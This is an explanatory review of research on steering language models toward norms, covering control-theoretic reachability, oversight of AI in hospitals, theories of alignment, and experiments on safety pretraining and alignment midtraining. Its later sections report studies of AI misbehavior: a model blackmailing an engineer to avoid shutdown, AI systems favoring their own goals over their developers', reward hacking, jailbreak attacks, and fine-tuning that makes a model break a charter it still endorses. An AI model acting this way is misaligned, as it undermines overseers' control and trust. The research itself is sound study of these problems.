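Engineers designing a controller usually ask first whether any sequence of inputs could bring the machine to the desired state. Stefano Soatto and colleagues asked a version of this question about language models in 2023, and Aman Bhargava and colleagues studied prompts as control inputs at around the same time. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) object in *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple, that earlier theory often depends on impractical assumptions. Their method requires only running a model many times and measuring a property of its output that has known limits, such as length or formality.

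Cheng and colleagues treat a conversation as a control system. The starting state is the text that opens the conversation, the user's later messages are the inputs, and the model's replies are the new states. The reachable set for an opening contains every measured value that some sequence of inputs can produce by a certain turn. The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every opening. If a model can write very casually after "Hello" but not after a paragraph from a contract, then very casual writing is in the reachable set for "Hello" but outside the controllable set. In practice, they count a value as controllable if it is reachable from at least 90% of openings.

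Nobody can try every prompt, so they estimate these sets by sampling. They divide the measured scale into N bins and draw requests at random from a chosen collection. Suppose a bin comes up with a probability of at least p. The chance that m samples all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m, and the chance that they miss at least one of N such bins is at most N × (1 − p)^m. To keep this below a tolerated risk δ, a tester needs

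m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and never fewer than N samples. With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the right side is 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. Cheng and colleagues checked this with Google's Gemma 3 4B. They used 10,000 responses as a stand-in for the full range of its behavior and repeated the estimate 200 times. The 104 samples gave the promised confidence, and about 40 would have done so in this case.

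The number of samples needed grows quickly when rare behavior matters. One of their worked examples asks whether prompts can keep a model's toxicity score within a certain range, with 8 bins and p = 0.001. They give 2,204 samples, but the formula requires 5,073; the smaller figure seems to come from mixing two kinds of logarithm. Controllable sets require even more samples because the tester has to repeat the procedure for many openings. With 10 bins, p = 0.05 and the other settings used in their experiments, 64 openings with 198 samples each would be enough, for a total of 12,672 conversations.

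### What the control experiments found

In the main language experiment, three small open models had to write a story with a certain degree of formality. A separate program scored each story, and the model received an automatic message with the score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, no model could cover the whole range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B could, but SmolLM3 3B could not.

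Even the successful models often overshot, although the feedback included both the requested score and the last one. In one conversation, Qwen3 4B had to write a story that was 96.31% formal. Its first answer scored 99.72%. After being told three times that its answer was too formal, it had changed little in the story and still scored 99.64%.

Larger versions of Qwen3 covered more of the range, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by an average of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random answers. Success on one task did not predict success on another. For average word length, Gemma 3 4B could reach 61% of the requested range and Qwen3 4B only 7%, partly because Qwen3 produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

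Tests on image models showed that a value can be reachable even when nobody can steer the model to it. Cheng and colleagues asked for pictures with a given color saturation. Two models, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced pictures across the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The main text of *GenCtrl* describes saturation as not controllable, while its appendix calls these two models "theoretically controllable". The appendix is correct under the formal definition, but the main text is closer to what a user would mean by "controllable".

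A tester can therefore use a reachable set to learn whether a suitable request exists, which is closer to what Vafa and colleagues call producibility than to what they call steerability. Cheng and colleagues check whether the result matches the user's request by reporting correlations and average errors separately. The guarantees also hold only for the chosen collection of requests and openings.

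The newest models in the rewriting and control experiments date from 2025, and Cheng and colleagues used language models with at most 14 billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

### Including people and institutions in the system

In all of these tests, the person stays the same while the model's output changes. But a hospital's AI assistant may also change how people behave. If it answers questions about absences reliably, patients may stop asking the nurses, and staff may stop checking what it tells people.

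Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, therefore extends the controlled system from the model to the organization around it. He writes its behavior as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

Here x is the state of the whole arrangement at time t, including the model's version, its interface design and how heavily people rely on it. The interventions u range from showing a warning on the screen to withdrawing a model, and w stands for disturbances such as new kinds of patients or attempts at manipulation. Nobody can observe x completely, so the people in charge depend on a few monitored signals.

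The stack has six layers. Designers translate values into measurable limits, study how the system may affect people and institutions, and build in safeguards. The interface shows users how uncertain the system is and lets them easily overrule it. Auditors keep measuring after release, and a governing body that includes affected groups sets the limits and can order changes. Software can respond within moments, for instance by passing an uncertain case to a person, while the governing body works over weeks or months.

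One monitored signal is the share of decisions that people meaningfully review. In Basir's example of a system that helps an emergency room decide whom to treat first, this share must stay at or above 0.8. If 300 of 1,000 recommendations went through without meaningful review, the share would be 0.7, and the hospital would have to respond, perhaps by sending more cases to clinicians or going back to an earlier model. Basir recommends the smallest intervention that brings the signals back within their limits.

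Basir illustrates this design only with hypothetical cases and does not claim to guarantee that the system will stay within its limits. Nobody knows the function f for a real hospital, so an engineer cannot calculate the effect of an intervention in advance, the way one can for a rudder using Nomoto's model. Some of the signals are also doubtful. His measure of "fairness drift" compares the system's current predictions for a group with its original ones, so a correction that made an unfair system fairer would count as drift.

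### From formality to norms

Length, formality and reading difficulty are properties of a text. Whether a text follows a norm also depends on the setting. Without information about the setting, a program must give the sentence "Maria is recovering from surgery" the same score in the office and in the bakery.

Even formality is hard to capture in a formula. When Chang and colleagues had a small language model compare original and rewritten texts, its judgments agreed with the formality formula only 73% of the time. The disagreement may come partly from the model's errors, but a formula for discretion would have to account for much more than parts of speech.

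The mathematics would allow better measurements. Chang and colleagues say testers could replace their formulas with other well-validated measures, and Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs simply into safe and unsafe. If people from the ward sorted replies into discreet and indiscreet, there would be only two bins, and 72 samples would be enough at p = 0.05 and 95% confidence. But 72 samples would cover only behavior that occurs in at least one conversation in 20. To catch a leak that occurs once in 1,000 conversations with the same confidence, the hospital would need about 3,700 samples, and somebody would have to judge them all.

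The reward function r in Vafa and colleagues' equation could already include a norm, because r can be any score that people are able to give. But the steerability gap depends on whose score it is. If a stranger phones to ask what is wrong with Maria, an assistant that tells him everything has a steerability gap of zero for him, because his reward function does not include Maria's interest.

Their test could be adapted to deal with this. Researchers could collect replies that the model has produced and that ward staff consider right for particular callers. They could then ask ward managers to write standing instructions that make the model answer the same way, and have other staff and patients judge the results. The score would depend on the expectations of the people whose norm it is, and the person steering the model would be someone who has to do so in practice.

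## Arguments about which norms to steer toward and how far

Even if a hospital could steer its assistant perfectly, someone would still have to decide what it should say about Maria, and Maria, her aunt and the ward manager may all want different answers. Economists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed ways to choose among such demands. They disagree about how much anyone can write down in advance, whose interests count, and what operators should not be able to make a system do.

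### Why written norms are incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructing an AI system with hiring a person. In practice, no employer can write a complete contract, which would set the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation so that the worker always had reason to do what the employer wants. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the buyer and seller probably don't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

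Contracts have gaps for several reasons. People can't foresee every situation, and working out terms even for the foreseeable ones takes time and money. A court may have no way to check whether some condition was met. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, or because a judge will be better able to fill it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar gaps in the reward functions that score an AI system's behavior during training, and they regard these errors as routine and largely unavoidable. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. A hospital's rule never to say why a colleague is absent has the same kind of gap, which goes unnoticed until a nurse is away with an infection that her patients need to know about.

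Human contracts are incomplete, but they work because law and culture supply the missing terms. In a 2025 talk, *Alignment is social*, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield gave the example of a worker who earns a dollar for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, a robot with the same reward would knock it over. The worker walks around it, although the contract has no term about vases, because the worker can imagine losing pay, the job or a good reputation.

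Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the economics of contracts can apply to machines, even though a worker has private interests and a machine has only the goal its designers gave it. A machine pursues the reward its designers specified, they say, so when that reward differs from what the designers intended, the machine behaves like a worker with interests of its own.

The comparison is also weaker for language models, because they have learned from text much of what people leave unsaid. A current assistant would probably know to avoid breaking a vase, but it would still have to guess which unstated terms a particular ward assumes.

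### Institutions as the source of norms

Hadfield thinks developers misunderstand where norms come from when they train a model on people's preferences or on a behavior specification. In her account, people's judgments about what is acceptable come largely from institutions. She counts courts and legislatures as institutions, but also ordinary discussions about whether a coworker was wrong to leave the milk out, because those have rules too. A written constitution settles little without such institutions. For example, "due process" is general enough to survive centuries of change, and courts have to decide what it means in each case.

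She therefore wants AI systems to have what she calls normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts. She recommends paying attention to what people punish and which authorities they consult first. This matters most for "silly rules", which don't directly affect anyone's welfare and which nobody could derive from general principles. For example, a ward might expect staff to refer to absent colleagues only by surname. In August 2025 her laboratory was studying whether AI agents recognize such rules better when prompted to watch for punishment.

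An audience member suggested that people have a mental model of their institutions, which developers could extract through feedback. Hadfield agreed that people have such models but said that institutions keep changing, as mask norms did during the COVID-19 pandemic, so an AI system would have to keep observing them.

Another questioner worried that institutions run partly by AI would depend less on people and could drift from what people want. Hadfield answered that an AI system can follow institutions without taking part in them, so it could respect a jury's verdict without serving on the jury. But she conceded that corporations, which are also artificial entities, have had a large and partly harmful influence on the institutions around them.

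Another difficulty with Hadfield's account is that people also use punishment to enforce bad norms, such as a ward's habit of shunning anyone who reports a mistake. Hadfield was describing how norms work, and she left it to a society's institutions to decide which norms AI should help to change. That is little help to a nurse whose own ward enforces a bad norm.

### The operator and everyone else

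Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever happens to others. This is close to what Christiano means by alignment. A system has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ when the system creates externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them.

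In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people active on a social network, and it greatly increases political polarization. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, it has achieved direct alignment but failed at social alignment. The software could be identical in both cases. Better steering would help Mark repair the damage in the first case, but in the second it would only help him increase engagement further.

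A developer aligning a system with society would ideally have a ranking of all the options. Economists often build one with a social welfare function, which combines individuals' welfare into one score. Suppose one policy gives three people welfare scores of 9, 9 and 1, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5. A utilitarian function adds the scores, so it ranks the first policy higher, by 19 to 17. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the worst-off person's score, so it ranks the second policy higher, by 5 to 1.

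People also disagree in ways that voting cannot resolve. Suppose three employees rank three policies for the assistant. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each policy loses to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, when there are at least three options, any method of combining people's rankings that avoids all such faults and meets a few modest conditions must let one person dictate the result.

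Korinek and Balwit accept this and settle for a partial ranking. Nearly everyone might agree that telling a stranger Maria's diagnosis is worse than either giving her return date or saying nothing, but disagree about how to rank those two. They call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings people agree on. Human rights and data protection law already record some of that agreement. Small groups usually agree on more than large ones, so a ward could give its assistant much more detailed guidance than a whole country could.

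Where people disagree, society sometimes deliberately leaves the choice to individuals. In other cases the conflict is real, and Korinek and Balwit leave governance to resolve it. Their method therefore rules out the worst behavior but gives little guidance on the questions people argue about most.

### Three kinds of pluralism

A developer could also avoid choosing one answer for everybody. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which one model can serve people who disagree:

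- Under Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
- Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a perspective that somebody has chosen.
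- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. If 70% of a hospital's staff oppose sharing the reason for an absence, the model opposes it 70% of the time.

Each suits different work. A committee drafting a privacy policy could use a list of reasonable positions, and a researcher testing a survey could use a model that answers like the population. But an assistant on the phone has to choose one action on each call. A list of opinions on privacy wouldn't help the caller, and a model that matched the staff's views in proportion might tell three callers in ten about Maria's surgery.

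Sorensen and colleagues define steerable pluralism relative to a set A of attributes, which can be values, schools of thought or communities. A model M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for a question x and any attribute a in A, its answer M(x, a) is consistent with a or follows from it. A model may therefore be steerable among the norms of hospitals and offices but not those of family bakeries. To measure this, they suggest that people, or a scoring model trained for the purpose, rate how faithfully each answer reflects the attribute. A precise ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer, while a community whose members disagree may allow several.

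One argument is that a model fixed on one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. Studies cited in support, from 2022 and 2023, found that many language models of the time leaned toward the views of white, male, liberal and wealthy Americans.

The definition does not specify who chooses the attribute. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the approach as user sovereignty, with the model as a "steerable container" for values. But cultural alignment and personalization can conflict, and IEEE's guide gave a community's norms priority over a user's wishes. Personalization taken far enough becomes sycophancy, in which a model tells users whatever they want to hear.

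Sorensen and colleagues raise two objections themselves. Steering a model to a broad attribute, such as a nationality, can lead it to produce a stereotype, which testers can partly guard against by considering several attributes together. Somebody also has to decide which attributes to allow, since few people would want a model that anyone can steer toward hate speech. They favor steering to many attributes "within an acceptable range" but admit the choice of range may be subjective or arbitrary.

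### Limits that affected people could accept

Contractualist theories in moral and political philosophy offer a less arbitrary way to set that range. They hold that people with different values should follow the principles they would agree to under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that personal AI systems should be "reasonably steerable". Users could direct such a system as they prefer, but could not use it to severely or permanently harm others, or to stop other people's agents from achieving their goals.

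The second restriction is too strict if taken literally, because an agent that buys the last concert ticket stops every other agent from buying it. The test of agreement is more useful here, since most people would accept "first come, first served" but not a rule that lets an agent crash the ticket website to keep others out.

One way to make the test precise is to use the Nash product, which multiplies together each person's gain compared with having no agreement. Suppose the assistant in Maria's office can give a colleague either her return date alone or the date and the whole story. The date alone is worth 4 to the colleague and 3 to Maria, who gets fewer calls at home. The whole story is worth 7 to the colleague and 1 to Maria. The whole story has the higher sum, 8 to 7, but the date alone has the higher product, 12 to 7, so the Nash product favors the date alone. The product penalizes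 lopsided outcomes, and an option that left Maria worse off than no agreement would be ruled out because she would have no reason to accept it.

An agent can't negotiate every phone call, so Levine and colleagues want it to weigh the expected product against the effort of finding a good answer. Suppose simulating a negotiation gives an expected product of 12 and takes 3 units of effort, while following the staff handbook takes 0.1. After subtracting effort, the handbook is better for a routine call where it gives 10 (9.9 to 9), but the simulation is better for an unusual call where the handbook gives only 4 (9 to 3.9).

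The same reasoning can show when a rule no longer serves its purpose. In one of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbor has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban. A system that had this information and treated the rule as a stand-in for such agreements could support an exception.

But a simulated agreement is only a prediction. Maria has not consented just because a model calculates that she would have, and the model's estimate of how much she values her privacy may be wrong. Levine and colleagues accept that some cases, particularly new ones that involve many people, require real negotiation. They leave open how a system should recognize those cases and whom it should then ask. A mistake about either would mainly affect people outside the conversation.

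### Norms still under negotiation

Sometimes people have not yet reached an agreement for a model to predict. If a hospital merges two wards, and one shares news of absent colleagues while the other keeps it private, the staff have to work out a common norm. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object that researchers usually treat steerability as a control problem, in which somebody specifies values and the model follows them. This works poorly when the values are incomplete or in conflict, or when people still have to negotiate them.

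One proposal draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people coordinate by giving reasons that others can challenge. Several AI agents take roles such as clinician, administrator and patient advocate. Each role goes beyond a personality described in a prompt by specifying obligations, acceptable evidence, limits of authority and conditions for passing a question on. Each agent presents claims with evidence and has to answer criticism before it continues. The process ends with a synthesis, a decision by an arbitrator, or referral to people. The system keeps a record so people can examine and dispute how it reached a conclusion.

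However, a debate among AI agents, rather than among the nurses themselves, could produce a compromise that nobody on the ward has accepted. Whoever chooses the roles and the procedure for ending the debate also steers the result. Ratto and colleagues partly anticipate this by calling the selection of roles a governance decision, which the system should record and people should be able to contest. But they leave building and testing such systems to future work, so it is unclear whether the design would settle disputes better than an ordinary prompt.

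### Hard choices about vague terms

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that the people affected by an AI system should deliberate about its norms. They begin with the vagueness of words such as "safe". Philosophers illustrate vagueness with a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time, with no obvious point at which it stops being a heap. An engineer who thinks there is a hidden boundary will collect more data about people's preferences to find it. But Dobbe and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about an existing norm, where more data helps, from indeterminacy, where it doesn't help because no settled norm exists.

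They borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In such a choice, neither option is better and the two are not equal, yet people can compare them and care which one they get. The choice between Maria's privacy and a worried patient's peace of mind may be hard in this sense. If so, no formula can find the correct balance, and a developer who picks one has made a political decision.

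Dobbe and colleagues identify a dilemma at each of four stages of development. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Stage | Dilemma | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the purpose | Including more people or reaching a workable decision | Whether patients help to write the policy on absences |
| Choosing what the system represents | Leaving something out or representing it badly | Whether to record how callers are related to staff |
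| Setting and testing objectives | Meeting the specification or working well in practice | An assistant that leaks nothing in tests but won't name the nurse on duty |
| Putting the system into use | Letting people leave or giving them a say | Whether Maria can keep her details out of the system or get its rules changed |

They want channels for dissent at every stage, because objections can reveal problems that earlier feedback missed. If people still can't agree on what the system should represent, not building it should remain an option.

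Deliberation is slow, however, and it favors people who have time for meetings. Dobbe and colleagues would settle in advance only the disputes that would prevent the system from working, and leave the rest to the people affected. They also expect people to revisit the same questions as circumstances change. A hospital could work this way, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot consult everyone affected. Some companies have tried to gather public input on a smaller scale.

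### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people feared that nobody would be responsible for a machine's decision to kill. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, which *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) applies to AI systems more generally. The tracking condition requires a system, including the people who work with it, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it does and its possible effects.

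Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with temperature but not with humidity. An assistant that tracks the right reasons would respond to Maria's privacy and to a patient's medical needs, but not to how confident a caller sounds. One that refuses every question about staff fails the tracking condition, since its answer stays the same when the reasons change. Tracking also differs from steerability. If a hospital could easily instruct its assistant to hide medical errors, the assistant would be steerable but would not be responding to the reasons that matter.

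Critics say meaningful human control is ill-defined and gives designers no concrete guidance. In response, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties for designers to work toward. Designers should state the situations in which the system may operate, including both moral and technical limits. People and the AI should have compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Records should connect the AI's actions to the people whose decisions led to them.

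The third property rules out some arrangements that keep a person in charge only on paper. A driver may have the authority to take over from an automated car, but has no real ability to do so if the warning comes at the last second. A manager who signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has a similar problem.

These properties address the complaint about guidance better than the one about definition. Employers and job applicants, for example, may have different moral reasons, and the tracking condition does not determine whose should prevail. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred and want people to make the final judgment.

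### What arguments alone cannot settle

A hospital could accept any of these arguments without knowing whether its assistant will behave accordingly. Levine and colleagues tested a small part of their proposal on four models with 240 invented cases. In one, an AI agent had to decide whether to open a protected file whose owner could not be reached. Half the cases were hard, meaning that breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved.

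When prompted to apply rules, the models wrote little and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. When prompted to simulate a negotiation, they were almost always right but wrote the most. When allowed to choose between the two methods, they tended to save the longer one for hard cases, and both accuracy and length fell in between. The experiment shows that a prompt can change how these models reason about such cases. However, Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and set the correct answers themselves, using the result of an ideal negotiation as the standard for the hard ones, so the experiment does not show that affected people would accept the answers.

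A model can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of language models making decisions for organizations, argues that a steerable model should adopt an organization's policy, not just imitate its decisions. In one of the study's domains, models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organization's.

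Two assistants might keep Maria's surgery private on every test call, one because it follows the ward's norm and the other because it refuses to discuss anyone's health. Their answers would differ only when a nurse had an infection that her patients needed to know about. To tell the assistants apart before such a case arose, the hospital would have to change the instructions and the situation separately and compare the answers.

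## Experiments on pretraining and midtraining data

To find out how training data affects behavior, researchers train several copies of a model on text that differs only in part, then compare how the copies behave. If everything else is equal, a difference in behavior probably comes from the difference in text. Training several copies is expensive, so most of the models are small. Researchers also often train only one model per condition, which makes it hard to rule out chance.

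The main question is whether norms last longer when a model learns them early. Businesses often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. A hospital that fine-tunes its assistant on billing codes doesn't want that training to make the assistant less discreet.

### Filtering, rewriting, tagging and adding text

Suppose a developer's web data includes a forum thread in which office workers gossip about Maria's surgery. A developer who wants a discreet model has four options:

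- Filtering removes the thread. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories, scores each document, and the developer drops the worst ones. The model then also learns less about what gossip looks like.
- Rewriting keeps the information but changes how the text presents it. Another language model might turn the thread into an article about why the gossip hurt Maria.
- Tagging keeps the thread but adds a marker to it. The model learns what kind of text goes with the marker, so people can later steer the model toward or away from such text.
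- Adding leaves the thread alone and supplies synthetic documents, usually written by another language model, that describe the desired conduct. One might be a story about an assistant that tells a caller when Maria will return and nothing else.

### Markers for good and bad sentences

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives. The models had only 124 million parameters and learned from 3.32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). An automatic scorer rated the training text for qualities such as toxicity. One method filtered out the worst documents, and another trained the model to make bad sentences less likely. Two more gave higher-scoring text more weight. The simpler of these gives a sentence with score R a weight of e^(R/β), where β sets how much the scores matter. If β is 0.5, a sentence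 that scores 0 has a weight of 1, and one that scores −0.5 has a weight of about 0.37.

The best method overall was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each training sentence. The model learns from both kinds, and people then give it the "good" marker when it generates text. This reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, while performance on standard language tasks stayed about the same.

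Using the markers from the start also worked much better than pretraining a model normally and then fine-tuning it with markers on 1.6 billion tokens. But the model trained with markers from the start saw about twice as many marked tokens, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also doesn't show whether the good behavior would last through later training on something else.

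The markers can reflect only what the scorer detects. For privacy, Korbak and colleagues used a program that detects details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. It would find Maria's name in both "Maria is back on Thursday" and "Maria is recovering from surgery", but it was not built to detect that only the second sentence reveals medical information.

### Teaching a model about harmful text

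In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined all four methods in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Another language model rewrote pages with scores from 1 to 3. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The researchers turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and also turned these dialogues into articles that teach the same moral lessons.

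Finally, they inserted a warning marker at random places in harmful text. When the trained model writes, a search program keeps several continuations and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest marker probabilities and chooses the most likely text from the rest. If four continuations have marker probabilities of 1%, 3%, 20% and 45%, the program drops the last two, even if one of them would otherwise have been the model's first choice.

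Before any post-training, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. After post-training that included examples of refusals, all the models rarely complied with harmful requests, so testing only up to that stage would have shown little benefit from safety pretraining. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on school math problems, which are unrelated to safety, and tested them again.

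| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after math training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus markers and the search program | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the result worse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen harmful patterns and so had not learned how to respond to them. Moral lessons came after refusals, so the 5-point drop in the table does not show how well the lessons would work without the refusals.

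When Maini and colleagues introduced the marker only during post-training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the math training, compared with about 8% when the marker was in the pretraining text. This is their most direct evidence for starting early. But the model that learned the marker late had ordinary pretraining, so it apparently also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, which may explain some of the difference.

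The safety-pretrained models performed about as well as the ordinary one on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The introduction of *Safety Pretraining* mentions a modest increase in unnecessary refusals, but the paper's test with 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics found no such increase.

### When to start

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, followed up with models of the same size, each trained on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and markers to three models, one at the beginning of pretraining, one after 20% and one after 60%. Until then, each model trained only on safe text. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

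The best time to start depended on how people used the model. With ordinary text generation, models that started at 20% or 60% were safest both before and after post-training. After math fine-tuning, starting at about 20% worked best. With the search program that avoids the marker, starting at the beginning was generally best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the marker meant. The internal states of the model that started at the beginning also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly. But when attackers added strings of text optimized to defeat the model's refusals, the search program worked better with models that started at 20% or 60%.

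These results do not support a simple rule that earlier is better. They also provide little evidence about very late training, because a model that started on the special text at 60% of training still had 240 billion tokens left. Models that started earlier also saw more of this text, so the experiment varied amount as well as timing. Sam and colleagues reply that more of the text did not consistently make a model safer, which suggests that timing matters too.

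The results showed no clear loss of capability. The average score on seven tests was 37.2% for the model that started at the beginning, 36.7% for a start at 20%, 35.6% for a start at 60% and 36.1% with safe text only. However, these models solved only 5% to 7% of the school math problems, so a loss of more advanced abilities would not have shown up.

### Stories about how AI systems behave

Training text also contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that deceive people and research on how real AI systems might do so. A model that learns to predict such text might behave like the AI systems described in it.

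*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

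The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and has to choose between the developers' goals and its own. Tice and colleagues had written synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. They held out the remaining 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether the effect would spread. The table gives results before post-training.

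| Training text | Bad choices, questions with related documents | Bad choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the effect spread to situations that the documents had not covered. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The advantage persisted after further training on harmless material. However, good examples did not prevent a known problem in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general.

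Two results suggest that what a model learns first does not always stay with it. After post-training, the model trained on text about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues also got most of the benefit of good examples by adding them late. In one comparison after post-training, the model trained on good examples throughout made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that saw them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of them synthetic.

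The documents about good AI lowered average scores on seven capability tests from 49% to 45% when spread throughout training, and to 47% when added late. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, so they could not tell how much of the drop was due to chance.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the same kinds of documents on a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of documents about good AI, one on the same amount about bad AI, and one on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on math, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training. Their general capabilities did not differ significantly.

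On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less than in the original experiment. On most tests in realistic conversations, the copy trained on text about good AI and the copy trained on text about bad AI scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On tests that required carrying out tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehavior of any kind may make it easier for a model to learn good behavior later.

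### Documents about a behavior specification

A model cannot learn from general stories about good AI how a particular developer wants it to behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained versions of its model Claude on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution before post-training. The training data also included fictional stories in which AI characters behave well and the narration explains their reasons.

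In one test, a model learns that it is about to be shut down and could blackmail the engineer responsible. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than the same information presented as questions and answers.

Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. That training rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only success at reasoning tasks. This difference may partly explain why the two companies got different results. Anthropic was testing its own method, and the tests do not settle how much the documents reduce capability. The model also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, which suggests it had not fully adopted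 the documents' content.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied when such training fails. They invented a world in which an AI system assigns trading trips to crews. Under its charter, the system must give each trip to the qualified crew that has had the fewest trips that year. If one qualified crew charges 100 coins and has made nine trips, and another charges 150 and has made two, the system should choose the second crew, while a system that maximizes profit would choose the first.

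Models with 12 to 110 billion parameters were trained on 190 million tokens of documents about AI systems that follow the charter. They were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter favored, so the choice was consistent with either saving money or following the charter. When these motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, showed an assistant choosing profit over the charter. When asked in conversation, the model still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

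If the same thing happened to the hospital's assistant, it could explain the privacy policy correctly and still tell callers about Maria's surgery. The hospital would have to test what the assistant does, because asking about its principles would not reveal the problem.

The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. In another experiment, where the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised correct behavior on the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The improvement was even smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them.

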